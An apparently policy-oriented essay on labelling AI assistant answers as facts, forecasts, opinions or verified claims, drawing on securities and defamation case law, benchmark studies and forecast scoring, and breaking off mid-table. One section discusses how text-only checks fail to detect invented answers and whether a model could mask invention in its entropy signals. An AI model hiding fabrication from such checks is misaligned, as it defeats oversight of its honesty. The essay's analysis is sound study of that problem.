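Companies often support a forecast with a claim about the present, and investors then sue over the combined statement. Quality Systems sold electronic records software to medical practices. In 2011 and 2012, its executives told investors that its pipeline of expected sales was growing, at one point to record levels, and used this to support forecasts that earnings per share would rise at least 20%. Earnings per share then fell 19% in one quarter from a year earlier. Investors alleged that the executives had been watching live sales data that showed the decline.

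The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reinstated *In re Quality Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation* after a trial court dismissed it. Judge Fletcher (2017) held that the safe harbor for forecasts does not protect a claim about the present just because a company joins it to a forecast. The company can also lose its protection for the forecast, because when a false fact supports a forecast, almost no warning is adequate unless it admits that the fact is false. The company said it had shown conference audiences a slide with a 372-word warning. The slide listed 18 factors that might upset its forecasts but did not mention that its description of the pipeline might be wrong. Fletcher found the same warning adequate for two forecasts that executives had made without a claim about the pipeline.

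*Harris v. Ivax* appears to reach the opposite result. In September 1996 Ivax predicted a quarterly loss of $43 million and listed five factors affecting its results. In November it reported a loss of $179 million, including a $104 million writedown of goodwill, the part of a business's purchase price that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. The list had not mentioned a writedown. Three of its factors had already happened, such as the bankruptcy of a customer that owed about $16 million, and two were expectations. Cox treated the whole list as one forward-looking statement, which the accompanying warnings protected. If a single fact took a whole list outside the safe harbor, executives would leave out the facts behind their predictions.

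The difference lies mainly in what the investors complained about. The Ivax investors alleged only that the list of facts left something out, not that any listed fact was false, and an omission is a defect of the whole list. Cox noted that a false statement about the customer's bankruptcy, for example, would have fallen outside the safe harbor on its own. *The Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements after Twenty Years* (2016), by Rosen and Carey, two lawyers who advise defendants, likewise argues that courts agree on the principles and differ over the particular words in each case. Fletcher counted five other appeals courts that leave the factual part of a mixed statement unprotected. Quality Systems' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2018), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, argued, however, that the Ninth Circuit's reading conflicted with other courts' decisions.

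Courts have trouble deciding how finely to divide a sentence, even when they agree on the principles. In one case that Rosen and Carey describe, a company said it was "on track" to meet its goals for the year, and the Third Circuit found no present fact separable from the forecast, though another court did when a company said it was "on track" to resolve a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration. The Fifth Circuit divided the phrase "estimated recoverable reserves" because the quantity of oil was an estimate, but "reserves" implied in that industry that someone had already tested the ground.

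For labels, *Quality Systems* offers the more useful approach, which is to judge the factual part separately. If inflation rose in one of the five months, the forecast label on (4) should not excuse the error. *Ivax* shows that a statement can mislead as a whole even when every part is accurately labeled. An assistant could label both halves of (4) correctly and omit that the central bank said last week it would not cut rates this year. Labels cannot reveal such an omission, so the rule would need a separate duty not to leave out facts of that importance. American law is less settled here. The SEC objected that *Ivax* might allow a warning to count as meaningful even if the company knowingly left out a fact far more important than anything it listed. In its order denying a rehearing in *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (2000), the Eleventh Circuit said only that the original panel had not considered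 this argument because nobody had raised it.

The comparison with securities law also fails in practice. Judges sort statements after an investor has pointed to particular words and said what was false about them. A provider has to label an answer before anyone knows which part will be disputed, so it has to separate the inflation figures from the forecast every time.

### An opinion can still mislead

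Lawyers often use "opinion" more broadly than the test above. In *Omnicare*, "the coffee is hot" is a statement of fact and "I think the coffee is hot" is an opinion, because "I think" admits some doubt. Under the test above, both are factual claims, since a thermometer would settle both, and the second is hedged. If a labelling rule used the broader sense, a provider could turn every unchecked claim into an opinion by adding "I think".

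*Omnicare* is still valuable for what it requires of people who give opinions. Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes. When it offered shares to the public, it wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued as well. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can nevertheless create liability in three ways:

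- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains a false supporting fact. The television executive might say that she believes her sets are the sharpest because they use a patented technology, when they do not.
- It leaves out facts about its basis, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite.

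The duty to reveal an opinion's basis has limits. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company need not mention the doubts, because readers do not expect every known fact to support an opinion. Investors who sue must identify the particular facts that were missing, but section 11 of the Securities Act, the provision at issue, does not require them to prove an intention to deceive. This makes the duty easier to adapt to AI assistants than rules that depend on what a speaker knew. Sincerity is hard to apply to a language model, but the other two grounds apply readily to (5).

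Sentence (5) gives no reasons, so it contains no supporting fact. Suppose the assistant adds "because you can leave it at any time without a charge", but the lender does charge borrowers who leave early. Labeling the whole sentence as opinion would then mislabel a false factual claim that the borrower could have checked, so the reason needs its own label.

The reason behind an opinion may also be a forecast. In a suit by an investor named Golub, a Ninth Circuit panel considered opinions from a company's board that arguably contained facts. According to the decision published by FindLaw, most of those supposed facts were forecasts of the company's performance, and the safe harbor protected them. If a legislature copied this result, the forecast behind (5) could keep its protection even though the borrower saw only the advice. The borrower should at least see the forecast, because anyone who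 doubts that rates will fall has good reason to doubt the advice.

The missing-basis ground is a more serious problem for (5). "Suits you" implies that the assistant has considered this borrower's circumstances. If it knows only the question "Should I fix my mortgage rate now?", it resembles an executive who praises her televisions without looking at any competitor's specifications. The problem is worse if the assistant ignored the borrower's earlier statement that a higher payment in two years would be unaffordable. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that a company can avoid liability by disclosing the basis of its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. An assistant could do both, which would tell the borrower far more than the word "opinion" would: "I don't know your income or plans. If you could afford a higher payment in two years, and you expect rates to fall, a two-year fix may suit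 you better."

Providers could object that readers expect less from a chat than from a company's formal filing. The Court did say that investors are entitled to expect more from a registration statement than from an off-the-cuff remark, and that they read every statement in light of the hedges and disclaimers around it. But it also said that readers infer more investigation from a specific statement. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests that someone has counted them, whereas "enough supply" does not. Assistants routinely give specific answers, often without investigating. A legislature could avoid years of argument about what borrowers reasonably assume by requiring assistants to state which personal facts their personal advice relies on.

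Defamation law supports the same approach to wording. An Ohio newspaper columnist wrote that a high-school wrestling coach, Michael Milkovich, lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The newspaper argued that the Constitution protected the column as opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to create a separate protection for opinion in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). It reasoned that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts about Jones and can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". Existing rules already protect statements on public matters that nobody could prove false, such as a complaint that a mayor shows ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin.

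For the same reason, "In my opinion, Lender X has the cheapest two-year fix" is still a factual claim, and a printed opinion label should not change that. Justice Brennan accepted most of the Court's reasoning but dissented because he thought readers could see where the columnist stopped stating facts and started guessing. His example was a speaker who says that Jones claims to be 25, that Jones looks 16, that they have never met before, and that Jones is probably lying about his age. Listeners know exactly how little evidence supports the conclusion. Brennan was in the minority on how to read the column, but his example is a good pattern for an assistant, which should give the known facts, say what is unknown, and then offer its judgement.

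Parker (2009), in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*, quotes a later assessment that media lawyers responded to the ruling by replacing "opinion" with "rhetorical hyperbole" in their briefs, and that most courts reached the results they would have reached anyway. AI providers would have a similar incentive to relabel sentences if one label carried less legal risk than the others. A regulator would therefore need to examine the sentences that providers call opinions at least as closely as those they call verified.

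### How well people sort statements

Ordinary readers find this sorting difficult even with simple examples. In *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), the Pew Research Center asked 5,035 US adults to classify five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements. It told them to call a statement factual whether or not they thought it was accurate, and an opinion whether or not they agreed with it. Only 26% classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% did so for all five opinions. Most people got at least three of the five right in each set, but someone guessing at random would do that half the time for either set.

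Many of the errors followed party lines. Among Democrats, 89% recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, compared with 63% of Republicans. The claim that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the US economy was one of the opinions, but 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans called it factual. People who wrongly called a factual statement an opinion also tended to disagree with it, so some were probably using "opinion" to mean "I don't believe this".

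In *Fact-opinion differentiation* (2024), Mettler and Mondak asked 2,500 US adults to classify 12 statements as facts or opinions, and 45.7% did no better than chance. People who knew more about politics did better. But the more strongly people favoured their own party over the other, the more often they classified their own side's statements as facts and the other side's as opinions. Liu and Ren (2026) report in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* that Brotherton and Son found something similar in 2021, namely that whether people call a claim a fact or an opinion depends partly on whether they agree with it.

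These results support labels because they suggest that many users would not sort an answer correctly by themselves. The same errors also make labels harder to produce, because developers commonly train and test classifiers on human judgements, and a panel that leans towards one party would pass its errors on to the system. Politically balanced panels and written tests would help. Mortgage questions should provoke less partisan feeling than a president's birthplace, though sentences about inflation or the central bank may not always be neutral.

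### How well models sort statements

Language models can do the simpler version of this task. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, to classify 61,514 claims in 30 languages as factual or opinion-based. The researchers agreed with 48 of the 50 labels they checked by hand. (The paper's title refers to a different task, in which models judged whether claims were true.) If errors were independent, a 4% error rate would mean that about 22% of six-sentence answers contained at least one wrong label. Because only 50 labels were checked, the real error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

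A larger difficulty is that the model sorted claims mostly by how they were presented. Its instructions defined a factual claim as one presented as a verifiable statement, and an opinion as one that expressed a belief or an evaluation. All the claims came from fact-checkers' files, and the researchers had already used GPT models to remove those without enough information for anyone to assess their truth, yet GPT-3.5 still classified 60% of the remainder as opinions. Sorting by presentation was reasonable for the study, but a labelling system that worked the same way would classify "I think Lender X is cheapest" as an opinion and excuse the provider from checking it.

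Liu and Ren asked eight models from five developers 104 questions, ranging from scientific facts to matters of taste, and phrased each question in five ways. Two other models then classified every sentence of the answers as factual or reported content, the answering model's own position, or filler. When the questions were phrased neutrally, most of the models almost never used phrases such as "I think", but their own positions typically made up 27% to 48% of the non-filler sentences. Software that searched for first-person phrases would therefore have missed most of the opinions in these answers. When the researchers asked what experts generally believe, the share of sentences giving the model's own position fell almost to zero.

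The study cannot show how accurately the two judging models sorted the sentences, because Liu and Ren had no human labels to compare with. They counted a label only when both judges agreed, treated the other sentences as filler, and did not record how often the judges disagreed. The judges also had to choose one main function for each mixed sentence, so (4) would have received a single label. A provider could not set disputed sentences aside as the researchers did, because borrowers probably need the most help with those. When two classifiers disagree about a sentence, the provider could split or rewrite it.

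Neither study had a separate category for forecasts, so neither measured the task that the proposed law would impose. Current models would probably do better than GPT-3.5, but even a perfect model would have trouble scoring well against human labels that conflict. Before making labels compulsory, a legislature could require providers to publish results on a shared set of sentences, including how often the human labellers agreed and a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. Separate rates matter because calling (3) a fact could lead a borrower to count on cuts that never come, while calling (1) a forecast would only make the borrower more cautious than necessary about a published rate.

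### Attribution instead of an opinion label

An assistant can sometimes avoid the problem by saying whose view it is giving. "Analysts at Y expect two rate cuts by next summer" turns (3) into a claim about the present that anyone can check against what the analysts published. Naming the source also tells the borrower more than the label "forecast" does, because the borrower can consider any record Y has of past predictions and any reason it has to favour one outcome.

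*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each statement in a model's training data as either a direct observation or a claim that someone made, with details such as the source and date. Most ordinary text would count as claims by default. The aim is to keep a model from treating something as true merely because people often write it. The paper sets requirements for this step without supplying a finished method, and it concerns training, so it does not show that an assistant could attribute its answers reliably. The default still makes sense for labeling answers. If nobody has checked a statement, the assistant should present it as something a named source said.

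Attribution can also make a guess look like a fact. If a provider checks that analysts at Y do expect two cuts, it could truthfully mark the sentence "verified", and a hurried borrower may then take the cuts themselves as verified. This could easily happen under the sorting scheme in Liu and Ren, which puts facts and reports of other people's views in the same category. That was suitable for finding a model's own opinions, but a provider that reused the scheme for labels would put the analysts' guess about next summer in the same class as the central bank's published rate.

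The choice of source can also mislead. If nine banks expect no cuts and Y expects two, a sentence that mentions only Y is accurate but gives the borrower a false impression of what banks expect. Y may also sell two-year fixed-rate mortgages. "Experts expect" is worse, because nobody can check it without knowing which experts. The missing-basis rule in *Omnicare* suggests disclosing the facts that would change how a reasonable borrower understood the statement. Here those facts would include Y's commercial interest and the disagreement among forecasters.

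A drafter could therefore let attribution add to a label but never replace it. The assistant would write "Forecast by analysts at Y, published 3 November: two rate cuts by next summer. Most other banks expect none." Any "verified" mark would apply to the quotation and its date, and the cuts would still be labelled a forecast. Attribution helps much less with (5). Analysts at Y may have published a view on two-year fixes in general, but they have never considered this borrower, so an assistant that applies their view to the case is giving its own advice.

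## Deciding what may be called verified

The proposal would let a provider label a statement "verified" once a person or system had checked it against a named source by a stated procedure. A legislature would still have to decide how demanding that procedure must be. Five standards are plausible, and the stricter ones generally cost more:

| Standard | What the provider does | Cost per sentence | Typical failure |
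|---|---|---|---|
| The model is confident | Reads a score that the model computes while writing | Very little | The model is confident and wrong |
| A cited page exists | Opens the link or looks up the reference | One lookup | The page is real but does not support the sentence |
| The cited page supports the sentence | Has a second model or a person compare the two | Reading one page | The page itself is wrong or out of date |
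| Independent sources agree | Finds and compares several pages | Several searches and comparisons | The pages all copied one source |
| A person checked | Pays a trained checker to consult the best source | Minutes of paid work | The check takes too long for a live chat, or the checker errs |

The first two do not compare the sentence with a source, so they do not meet the proposal's definition. Providers may still favour them because they are cheap enough to run on every sentence.

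### Why confidence is not enough

A model's confidence is not a reasonable standard for calling a claim verified, because current models often state guesses confidently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% at maximum effort, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol a rate of 55%.

Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals, so it does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives 177 wrong answers, which is 59% of the other 300 but about 18% of the total.

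A model can also have a low rate and still give unreliable answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports a rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, against 39% for GPT-5. Leaving partial answers aside, Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones, and GPT-5 about 49 for every 39. More than half of each model's answers were therefore wrong, though both models are now old and the questions were deliberately hard. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, as having the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

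Rates are also hard to compare over time if the questions change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. It then removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 51% to 59% between the two Astra models does not show that the newer one guesses more. A law that set a maximum rate would also have to specify a fixed set of questions.

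A model's confidence in a sentence may not be enough for a provider to decide whether to call it verified. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compared ten ways of extracting a confidence score from a model, using 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They measured how often a true statement scored higher than a false one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Their own method reached 78% in English but only 58% in Hindi, although it was better calibrated in Hindi. If half the statements are true, a method that scores every statement close to 50% is well calibrated, but its scores don't help the provider decide which statements to label as verified.

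### What a citation proves

Checking that a cited page exists catches invented references, but most models now cite real pages, which may not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 real citations from three models. An automated judge found that the cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

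Other audits give very different numbers, partly because they count different things. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that 50–90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, they found about 30% of individual statements unsupported. Whole responses fail more often because one bad citation is enough to fail a response. In a 2026 study described in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 individual claims insufficiently supported. The studies used different models, subjects and judges, so the lower figure does not by itself show that citations have improved.

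Citations can fail in this way because models do not necessarily write a sentence from the page they cite. Van Dort and Heuss traced the process inside one retrieval system and found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that answers mix claims supported by the attached citation, claims supported by search results that the assistant never cited, and claims that probably came from memory. Of the claims that had support, 30–46% were supported by the attached citation. When a citation does not support a sentence, the borrower cannot check the sentence by following the link, though it may still be true. A court in Munich has already ruled on AI claims that were absent from the linked sources.

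Asking an assistant to do more research does not necessarily make its report more accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write long reports with citations, and found that deeper searching lowered factual accuracy. Surface measures of citation quality stayed stable, so a regulator that counted working links would have missed the decline.

Even a page that supports the sentence may be wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three open models questions and passages that another model had rewritten to include plausible errors. The models gave mostly wrong answers to many questions they had mostly answered correctly without the passages, and their measured uncertainty stayed low. A support check would pass such answers because each sentence would match its page. If Lender X's own advertisement calls its two-year fix the cheapest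 on the market, sentence (2) has a supporting source but is still unverified in any useful sense.

Requiring several sources to agree reduces this risk only if the sources are independent. Two price-comparison sites may buy their figures from the same supplier, and some pages may repeat a language model's errors. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites a study by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector was run on 19,154 web pages cited in AI answers. It classified about 16% of them as AI-generated, although such detectors make mistakes. Agreement is also unnecessary for some facts. Three newspaper reports would add almost nothing to the central bank's own announcement as evidence for sentence (1). A rule could therefore name an authoritative source for each common type of fact and require agreement only where none exists.

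Human checking is the most expensive standard. If a checker needed five minutes per sentence and cost £24 an hour, each sentence would cost £2, and the borrower would have closed the chat before the checker finished. But a person could check the central bank's latest decision once, and the provider could reuse the result for every borrower until the next meeting. Human checking makes sense for a few facts that many people ask about, and for auditing the automatic checks on everything else.

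The third standard, support from the cited page, is probably the lowest that justifies the word "verified", provided the page is an appropriate source for the claim. The label should name the source and show whether a person or a system checked the claim against it.

### What the text alone cannot show

A regulator might try to enforce such a rule by reading assistants' answers or having another model read them. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that this cannot work, because an answer based on evidence and a plausible invention can be worded identically.

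Their first proof concerns a model that has no information except the question, such as "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should give the study's conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it does not. The model receives the same question in both cases, so its probability of giving each response is also the same. To be honest at least 90% of the time in both cases, it would have to state the conclusion with a probability of at least 90% and decline with a probability of at least 90%, which is impossible because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

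Retrieval removes this obstacle in principle, since the model can look for the study. The second proof therefore concerns how models learn. It assumes that a supervisor rewards answers but can do only a limited amount of checking, and that some invented answers would take more than that to check. In those cases, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward whether the answer is true or invented, so training cannot teach the model to tell the two apart. Adding more judges does not help if each sees only the text or the previous judge's verdict.

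Mason and Anand had a computer check the proofs, but they acknowledge that the step from their definitions to real systems is an informal argument. Their assumption about the effort needed to check a claim matters most. It is plausible for an obscure study but not for the central bank's rate, which anyone can look up in seconds. The argument therefore doesn't rule out labels based on actual lookups, but it does count against labels based on a second model reading the answer and finding it convincing.

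They propose that providers release more than the text. The additional output would include:

- the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment it wrote;
- the entropy at each step, which is low when the model strongly favoured one continuation and high when it was choosing among many;
- summaries of the model's attention, meaning which earlier parts of the text it drew on at each step;
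- pointers to the documents it retrieved.

One study tested entropy on four small open models with 200 questions, half of which had no true answer because they concerned invented people, future events and the like. The models' stated confidence tended to be higher for inventions than for correct answers. Entropy ranked the answers correctly about 76% of the time. With no checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Checking the 30% of responses with the most suspicious entropy raised this to 90.2%, while checking the 30% with the most suspicious length raised it to 87.6%. Entropy is therefore useful for deciding which sentences to check first, but it is only modestly better than counting words.

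The entropy check also fails on citations. A model can write "Smith et al., 2024" fluently even when no such paper exists, so invented references had lower entropy than real ones. Adding a reference lookup raised the final figure to 91.8%. Mason and Anand leave open whether developers could train a model to show low entropy while inventing things.

According to Mason and Anand, providers have been releasing less of this information over time, which leaves only the providers able to verify their models' honesty. A labelling law would therefore need to require providers to keep records. For each "verified" sentence, the provider could store the page as the system retrieved it, the time, the passage that supports the sentence, and the result of comparing the two. An auditor could then repeat the check without understanding the model.

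### Tagging where a claim came from

Such a record could begin with a provenance tag, which shows how the assistant obtained a claim. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) wrapped a language model in software that tags claims as recalled from training, retrieved from a document, inferred from other claims, or told by the user during the conversation. The software records which route produced the claim, so no classifier has to guess the origin from the wording.

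The software also estimates confidence in two ways, from the probability the model gave to its answer and from how often it repeats that answer when asked eight more times, and uses the lower of the two. The tag and the confidence together determine what the assistant may do:

| Origin of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Decline | Express strong doubt | Assert |
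| Retrieved | Express strong doubt | Express mild doubt | Assert |
| Inferred | Decline | Express strong doubt | Express mild doubt |
| Told by the user | Express strong doubt | Express mild doubt | Express mild doubt |

Under these rules, the assistant could never state sentence (4) without qualification, because it is an inference. It also could not present the borrower's guess about next year's income as a known fact.

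Cochinescu tested the system on a very small model, using 120 conversations about 60 countries and their capitals. Compared with a version that asserted everything, the system reduced confidently asserted falsehoods from 8.7% to 1.8%, but the share of questions answered also fell, from 92.5% to 83.3%. The tags contributed little. A version that used confidence without tags had a falsehood rate of 3.0%, and the 1.2-point difference was smaller than the two points Cochinescu had specified in advance as worthwhile. Four of the seven checks specified in advance failed. One reason is that the rules were too cautious about inferences and users' statements, since answers that expressed mild doubt were right 96.8% of the time.

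The system also had to decide when to accept a user's correction. When it already had an answer, it accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones. When it had none, it accepted every correction, true or false. An assistant should therefore never label a claim "verified" because the user insisted on it.

These results come from one small model and a narrow subject, so they are weak evidence of how well tags would work in a current assistant. They do show that tagging adds little delay, less than a tenth of a millisecond per conversation, not counting the extra answers the software requested from the model. A tag such as "recalled, not looked up" would also tell users how an answer was produced, which they often cannot see. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent 380 mental health requests to each of several models through their programming interfaces. One of them, gpt-5.4-mini, searched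 the web for only half of the requests and answered the rest at length without citations.

The table allows the assistant to assert a recalled claim if its confidence is high enough. That standard is too loose for a "verified" label, because in the tests the model gave a country's former capital with an average probability of 0.94. A labelling rule should exclude recalled claims until the assistant has looked them up.

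### How many labelled sentences would be false

No affordable check is perfect, so a regulator also needs to decide how many errors to tolerate. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 factual sentences, of which 900 are true. An automatic checker passes 98% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "verified" | 882 | 30 | 912 |
| Not labelled | 18 | 70 | 88 |
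| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 912 labelled sentences, 30 (3.3%) are false. That is well below the 10% error rate of the unchecked text, even though the checker misses almost a third of the false sentences. Of the 88 unlabelled sentences, 70 are false, so a missing label would be a strong warning if readers took it as one.

The same checker's labels would be much less reliable on harder questions. If only 700 of the 1,000 sentences were true, it would label 686 true sentences and 90 false ones as verified, so 11.6% of the labelled sentences would be false. A provider could advertise that its checker "passes 98% of true statements" even if its labels were unreliable on mortgages. A legal standard should limit the share of labelled sentences that are false, for each subject separately.

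The provider could meet a lower limit by making the checker stricter. In the original example, a checker that passed 90% of the true sentences and 5% of the false ones would label 815 sentences, of which 5 would be false. But 90 true sentences would have no label, and more than half of the 185 unlabelled sentences would be false. The regulator has to weigh fewer false labels against more true statements that look doubtful.

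To find out whether a provider meets the limit, an auditor can draw labelled sentences at random and check them by hand. The usual formula for the sample size is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e², where p is the expected error rate, e is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate of 3% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives about 1,100 sentences. At five minutes each, checking them would take roughly 90 hours, which a large provider could easily pay for. Halving the margin would require four times as many sentences, and each subject that needed its own error rate would need its own sample.

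The formula assumes that the sentences are independent, but an assistant's sentences often are not. Cochinescu's conversations reused the same 60 facts. Treating each conversation as independent gave a plausible range of 0.60 to 0.73 for one key score, above the 0.5 expected by chance. Allowing for the repeated facts widened the range to 0.45 to 0.89, which includes 0.5. An audit of 1,100 sentences that included the central bank's rate 300 times would likewise be less precise than the formula suggests.

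A larger sample cannot correct for mistakes by the auditors. If they wrongly marked 2% of the true sentences as false, a real error rate of 3% would appear as almost 5%. The two judges in *OpenBioRQ* disagreed more than 2% of the time, so the auditors would need written rules and a second opinion on disputed sentences.

### When a fact goes out of date

Sentence (1) can pass a check and later become false. Suppose the model's training data ends in March, the borrower asks in December, and the central bank has met six times in between. If each meeting had a one-in-four chance of changing the rate, the chance that it stayed the same would be about 18%. The model's information was correct in March, but presenting it in December as the result of the "last meeting" is a guess. In a similar example from Zhou and colleagues, an open model answered "Joe Biden" when asked to name the US president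 without any supporting text.

Retraining only partly solves the problem of outdated knowledge. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) tested five ways of giving language models new scientific findings, some through further training and some by supplying the text with the question. At best, the models kept 85.9% of their existing knowledge and acquired 71.7% of the new knowledge, and no single method did best on every measure. Those models are now old, but even perfect retraining would miss anything that changed between the latest training run and the borrower's question. The assistant therefore has to look up changeable facts when it answers.

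Securities law can largely avoid this problem because a company filing carries a date. "Revenue last year was $430 million" refers to a fixed period, and investors who read the filing two years later can see how old it is. The company usually has no duty to update the filing when circumstances change. But an assistant makes a new statement each time someone asks. Dating the answer, as the EU requires for investment recommendations, would not be enough, because an answer written seconds ago may rest on evidence that is a year old.

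The label therefore needs the date of the evidence, and it should expire sooner for facts that change more often. Lender X's price might need checking every few hours, but the central bank's rate normally needs checking only after each meeting. A safer version of (1) would be "The central bank held its rate at 4% on 5 November, according to its announcement. This was checked today, and the next meeting is on 17 December." The first sentence will still be true next year, and the borrower can see from the second when to check again.

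## Stating a forecast so that it can be checked

Nobody can verify sentence (3), "Two rate cuts are likely by next summer", on the day the borrower reads it, but the assistant can word it so that people can tell later whether it was right. The current wording is so vague that the provider could defend the forecast after nearly any outcome. "By next summer" might mean the start of June or the end of August, a single half-point cut might count as one cut or two, and "likely" might mean slightly better than even or almost certain.

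### What a checkable forecast contains

A forecast that other people can check needs five elements:

- the event, defined closely enough that people who disagree about the forecast would agree on whether it came true;
- the date by which events will settle it;
- a probability;
- the main assumptions behind it;
- the date of the information it uses.

With all five, sentence (3) would read: "Forecast: there is a 65% chance that the central bank will announce at least two rate cuts by 30 June 2027. This depends mainly on inflation staying below 3%. The forecast is based on information up to 1 December 2026." A half-point cut would count as one cut, because the forecast counts announcements.

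Company forecasts usually contain some of these elements. "We expect revenue of $500 million next year" gives a quantity and a period, and the EU's rules for investment recommendations also require the assumptions and the date. But the US safe harbor does not require a probability, and revenue will almost never be exactly $500 million. "There is an 80% chance that revenue will be between $450 million and $550 million" would be easier to judge, because about 80% of the results should fall inside the range across many such forecasts.

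A provider can use a forecast's assumptions as excuses. If inflation rises to 4% and the cuts never come, the provider could argue that its 65% applied only while inflation stayed low. The assistant should therefore give an overall probability that already allows for the assumption to fail. If the chance of two cuts is 75% with inflation below 3% and 25% otherwise, and there is an 80% chance that inflation stays below 3%, the overall probability is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%. The assistant could add that the chance would drop to about 25% if inflation went above 3%, so the borrower would know to watch inflation.

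### Words and numbers

In 1951, US intelligence agencies described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, recalls in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant a chance of about 65%, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower one. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. He concluded that their duty had been to find language that "would convey to the reader our exact judgment".

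"Likely" causes the same trouble, even among organisations that define it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for any probability of at least 66%. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, uses it for 55% to 80%. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to take their terms from one of two lists:

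| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A legislature could adopt a table like this for assistants, but some of the ranges are too wide for a financial decision. Suppose a two-year fix, compared with a five-year one, would save the borrower £1,500 if the two cuts come and cost an extra £3,000 if they don't. At a 55% chance of cuts, the borrower loses £525 on average by choosing the two-year fix. At 80%, the borrower gains £600. "Likely" covers both probabilities, so the assistant should give the percentage as well.

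Some analysts dislike even the table. A contributor to The Cipher Brief calls it "restrictive and cumbersome" and recalls debates about whether something was likely or very likely, when the reader needed to know only that it was likely. The contributor also says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the scale, which the article defines as less than 30% of the time. In the directive, "unlikely" can mean anything up to 45%, and this difference is an argument for having a shared scale. Software could apply the table without this inconvenience, but it would still need a sound probability to start from.

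The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the information they rely on from their assumptions and judgements, much as an assistant would have to separate the parts of sentence (4). When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong.

The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Likelihood is the chance of the event, while confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a coin toss has a 50% chance of heads. Someone who knows nothing about a central bank might also give a 50% chance of a rate cut, but with very low confidence. An assistant could follow this rule by writing, "There is a 65% chance of two cuts. The evidence for this estimate is weaker than usual, because the latest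 wage figures are two months old."

### Scoring a set of forecasts

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, since an event given a 65% chance should fail to happen about a third of the time. Over many forecasts, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

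Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, and seven happen. Each of the seven adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each of the other three adds (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. The average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The same ten outcomes would give these scores for other probabilities:

| Probability given to all ten events | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
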